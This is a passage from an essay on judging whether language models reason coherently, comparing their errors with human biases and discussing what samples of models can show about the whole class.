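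Testing also showed that models often write a faulty step in a proof and then reject the same step when they see it alone. This suggests that the model has the relevant rule but fails to follow it, because a model that rejects a bad inference must be able to recognise it in some way. The model is still open to the charge of irrationality, since accepting an inference in one place and rejecting it in another is inconsistent, if the model accepts anything at all.

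#### Human biases

People make errors of this sort too. Some judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank clerk and a feminist than to be a bank clerk, which can't be true. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people rely on a shortcut in certain situations. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, nobody concludes that human beings can't compare such probabilities.

People and language models seem to share two errors. People who study the words "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list, much as a chatbot may state a plausible falsehood as fact. And when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer.

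The networks trained on invented text also had something like the human bias towards believable conclusions. Betz and Richardson found that premises nearly always raised a network's credence in a conclusion that followed from them, but if that credence was very low beforehand, it stayed well below 1.

The comparison with people shows that a system can fail systematically and still have an ability, but not that language models have it. We have plenty of other evidence that people can reason about probability, and a model might make a human mistake only because its training text contains many examples of it. The comparison also doesn't make the mistake rational. Judging that someone is more likely to be a feminist clerk than a clerk is an error of reasoning, however common it is.

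### What a sample of models can support

The cause of one model's failure also affects what we can conclude about other models. If a model fails because of how its text is divided into tokens, other models that divide text the same way will probably fail too. If it fails because of one company's choice of training data, we learn little about other models.

The scores from Arkoudas and Batzoglou show the risk of generalising from one model. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within four percentage points of one another on a popular test of mathematical answers, but they scored 35%, 49% and 94% on a task of writing simple proofs. Someone who had tested only GPT-4.1 would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether language models can write proofs from someone who had tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

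Even testing many models supports only limited conclusions about the class. Suppose researchers drew seven models at random from all language models, and every one failed a test. They could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 35% of all models would pass it (because 0.65⁷ is about 0.05). If they drew 24 models and all failed, the figure would be about 12%. Real samples are not random, since researchers tend to choose well-known models, and several often come from the same company. Models that share training text and methods are likely to share faults, so 24 of them provide less evidence about the class than 24 independent cases would.

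"Most language models" is also ambiguous. It could mean most of the language models anyone has trained, including thousands of small experimental ones, or the few chatbots that handle most conversations. A study of GPT-2 and Pythia provides some evidence about the first group but very little about the second.

Betz and Richardson defend the hypothesis that suitably trained language models *may* show advanced rational skills. They point out that no particular model's failure can refute it. Even if every existing model failed, that would only be inductive evidence against it, since someone might train a better one. Because the claim is existential, one suitable model would verify it, and they offer their own networks as examples. A critic could reply that these networks meet only a low standard for "advanced", since they are noisy Bayesians at most and use a language with two verbs.

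The table sets out what a sample can do for each kind of claim about compliance, and what a single exception does to it.

| Claim | What a sample can show | What one exception does |
|---|---|---|
| Some language model can reason coherently | One good case establishes it | A failure leaves it standing |
| Most language models are incoherent | A large, fair sample supports it | Almost nothing |
| Every language model is incoherent | Failures support it but never prove it | Refutes it |
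| Language models are by nature incoherent | Failures support it if a shared cause explains them | Calls for an explanation of the exception |
| Training for truthfulness makes models more coherent | Comparisons before and after training support it | Refutes it only if the claim allows no exceptions |

A model that passes a test of coherence refutes the claim that every language model is irrational only if the test is a serious one. A network that gives every word the same probability gets a perfect score on the error-based test of Bayesian updating, but nobody would offer it as proof that language models can be rational.

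Claims about most models also go out of date. The models whose proof scores appear above came out in 2025, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou report strikingly rapid advances over the period they cover. The claim that most language models write poor proofs could be true of those models but false of the ones on sale in autumn 2026, so the claim should include a date.

Findings from comparisons within a model family should hold for longer than findings about single models. Imran and colleagues compared small and large models from the same developers, which removes many of the differences between companies' methods. Researchers could study post-training in the same way. They could measure the coherence of base models from many families, train half of each family's copies for truthfulness and the other half for something else, such as a pleasant style, and measure again. If the copies trained for truthfulness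 became more coherent in nearly every family, that would support a general claim about the effects of such training, including on untested models.
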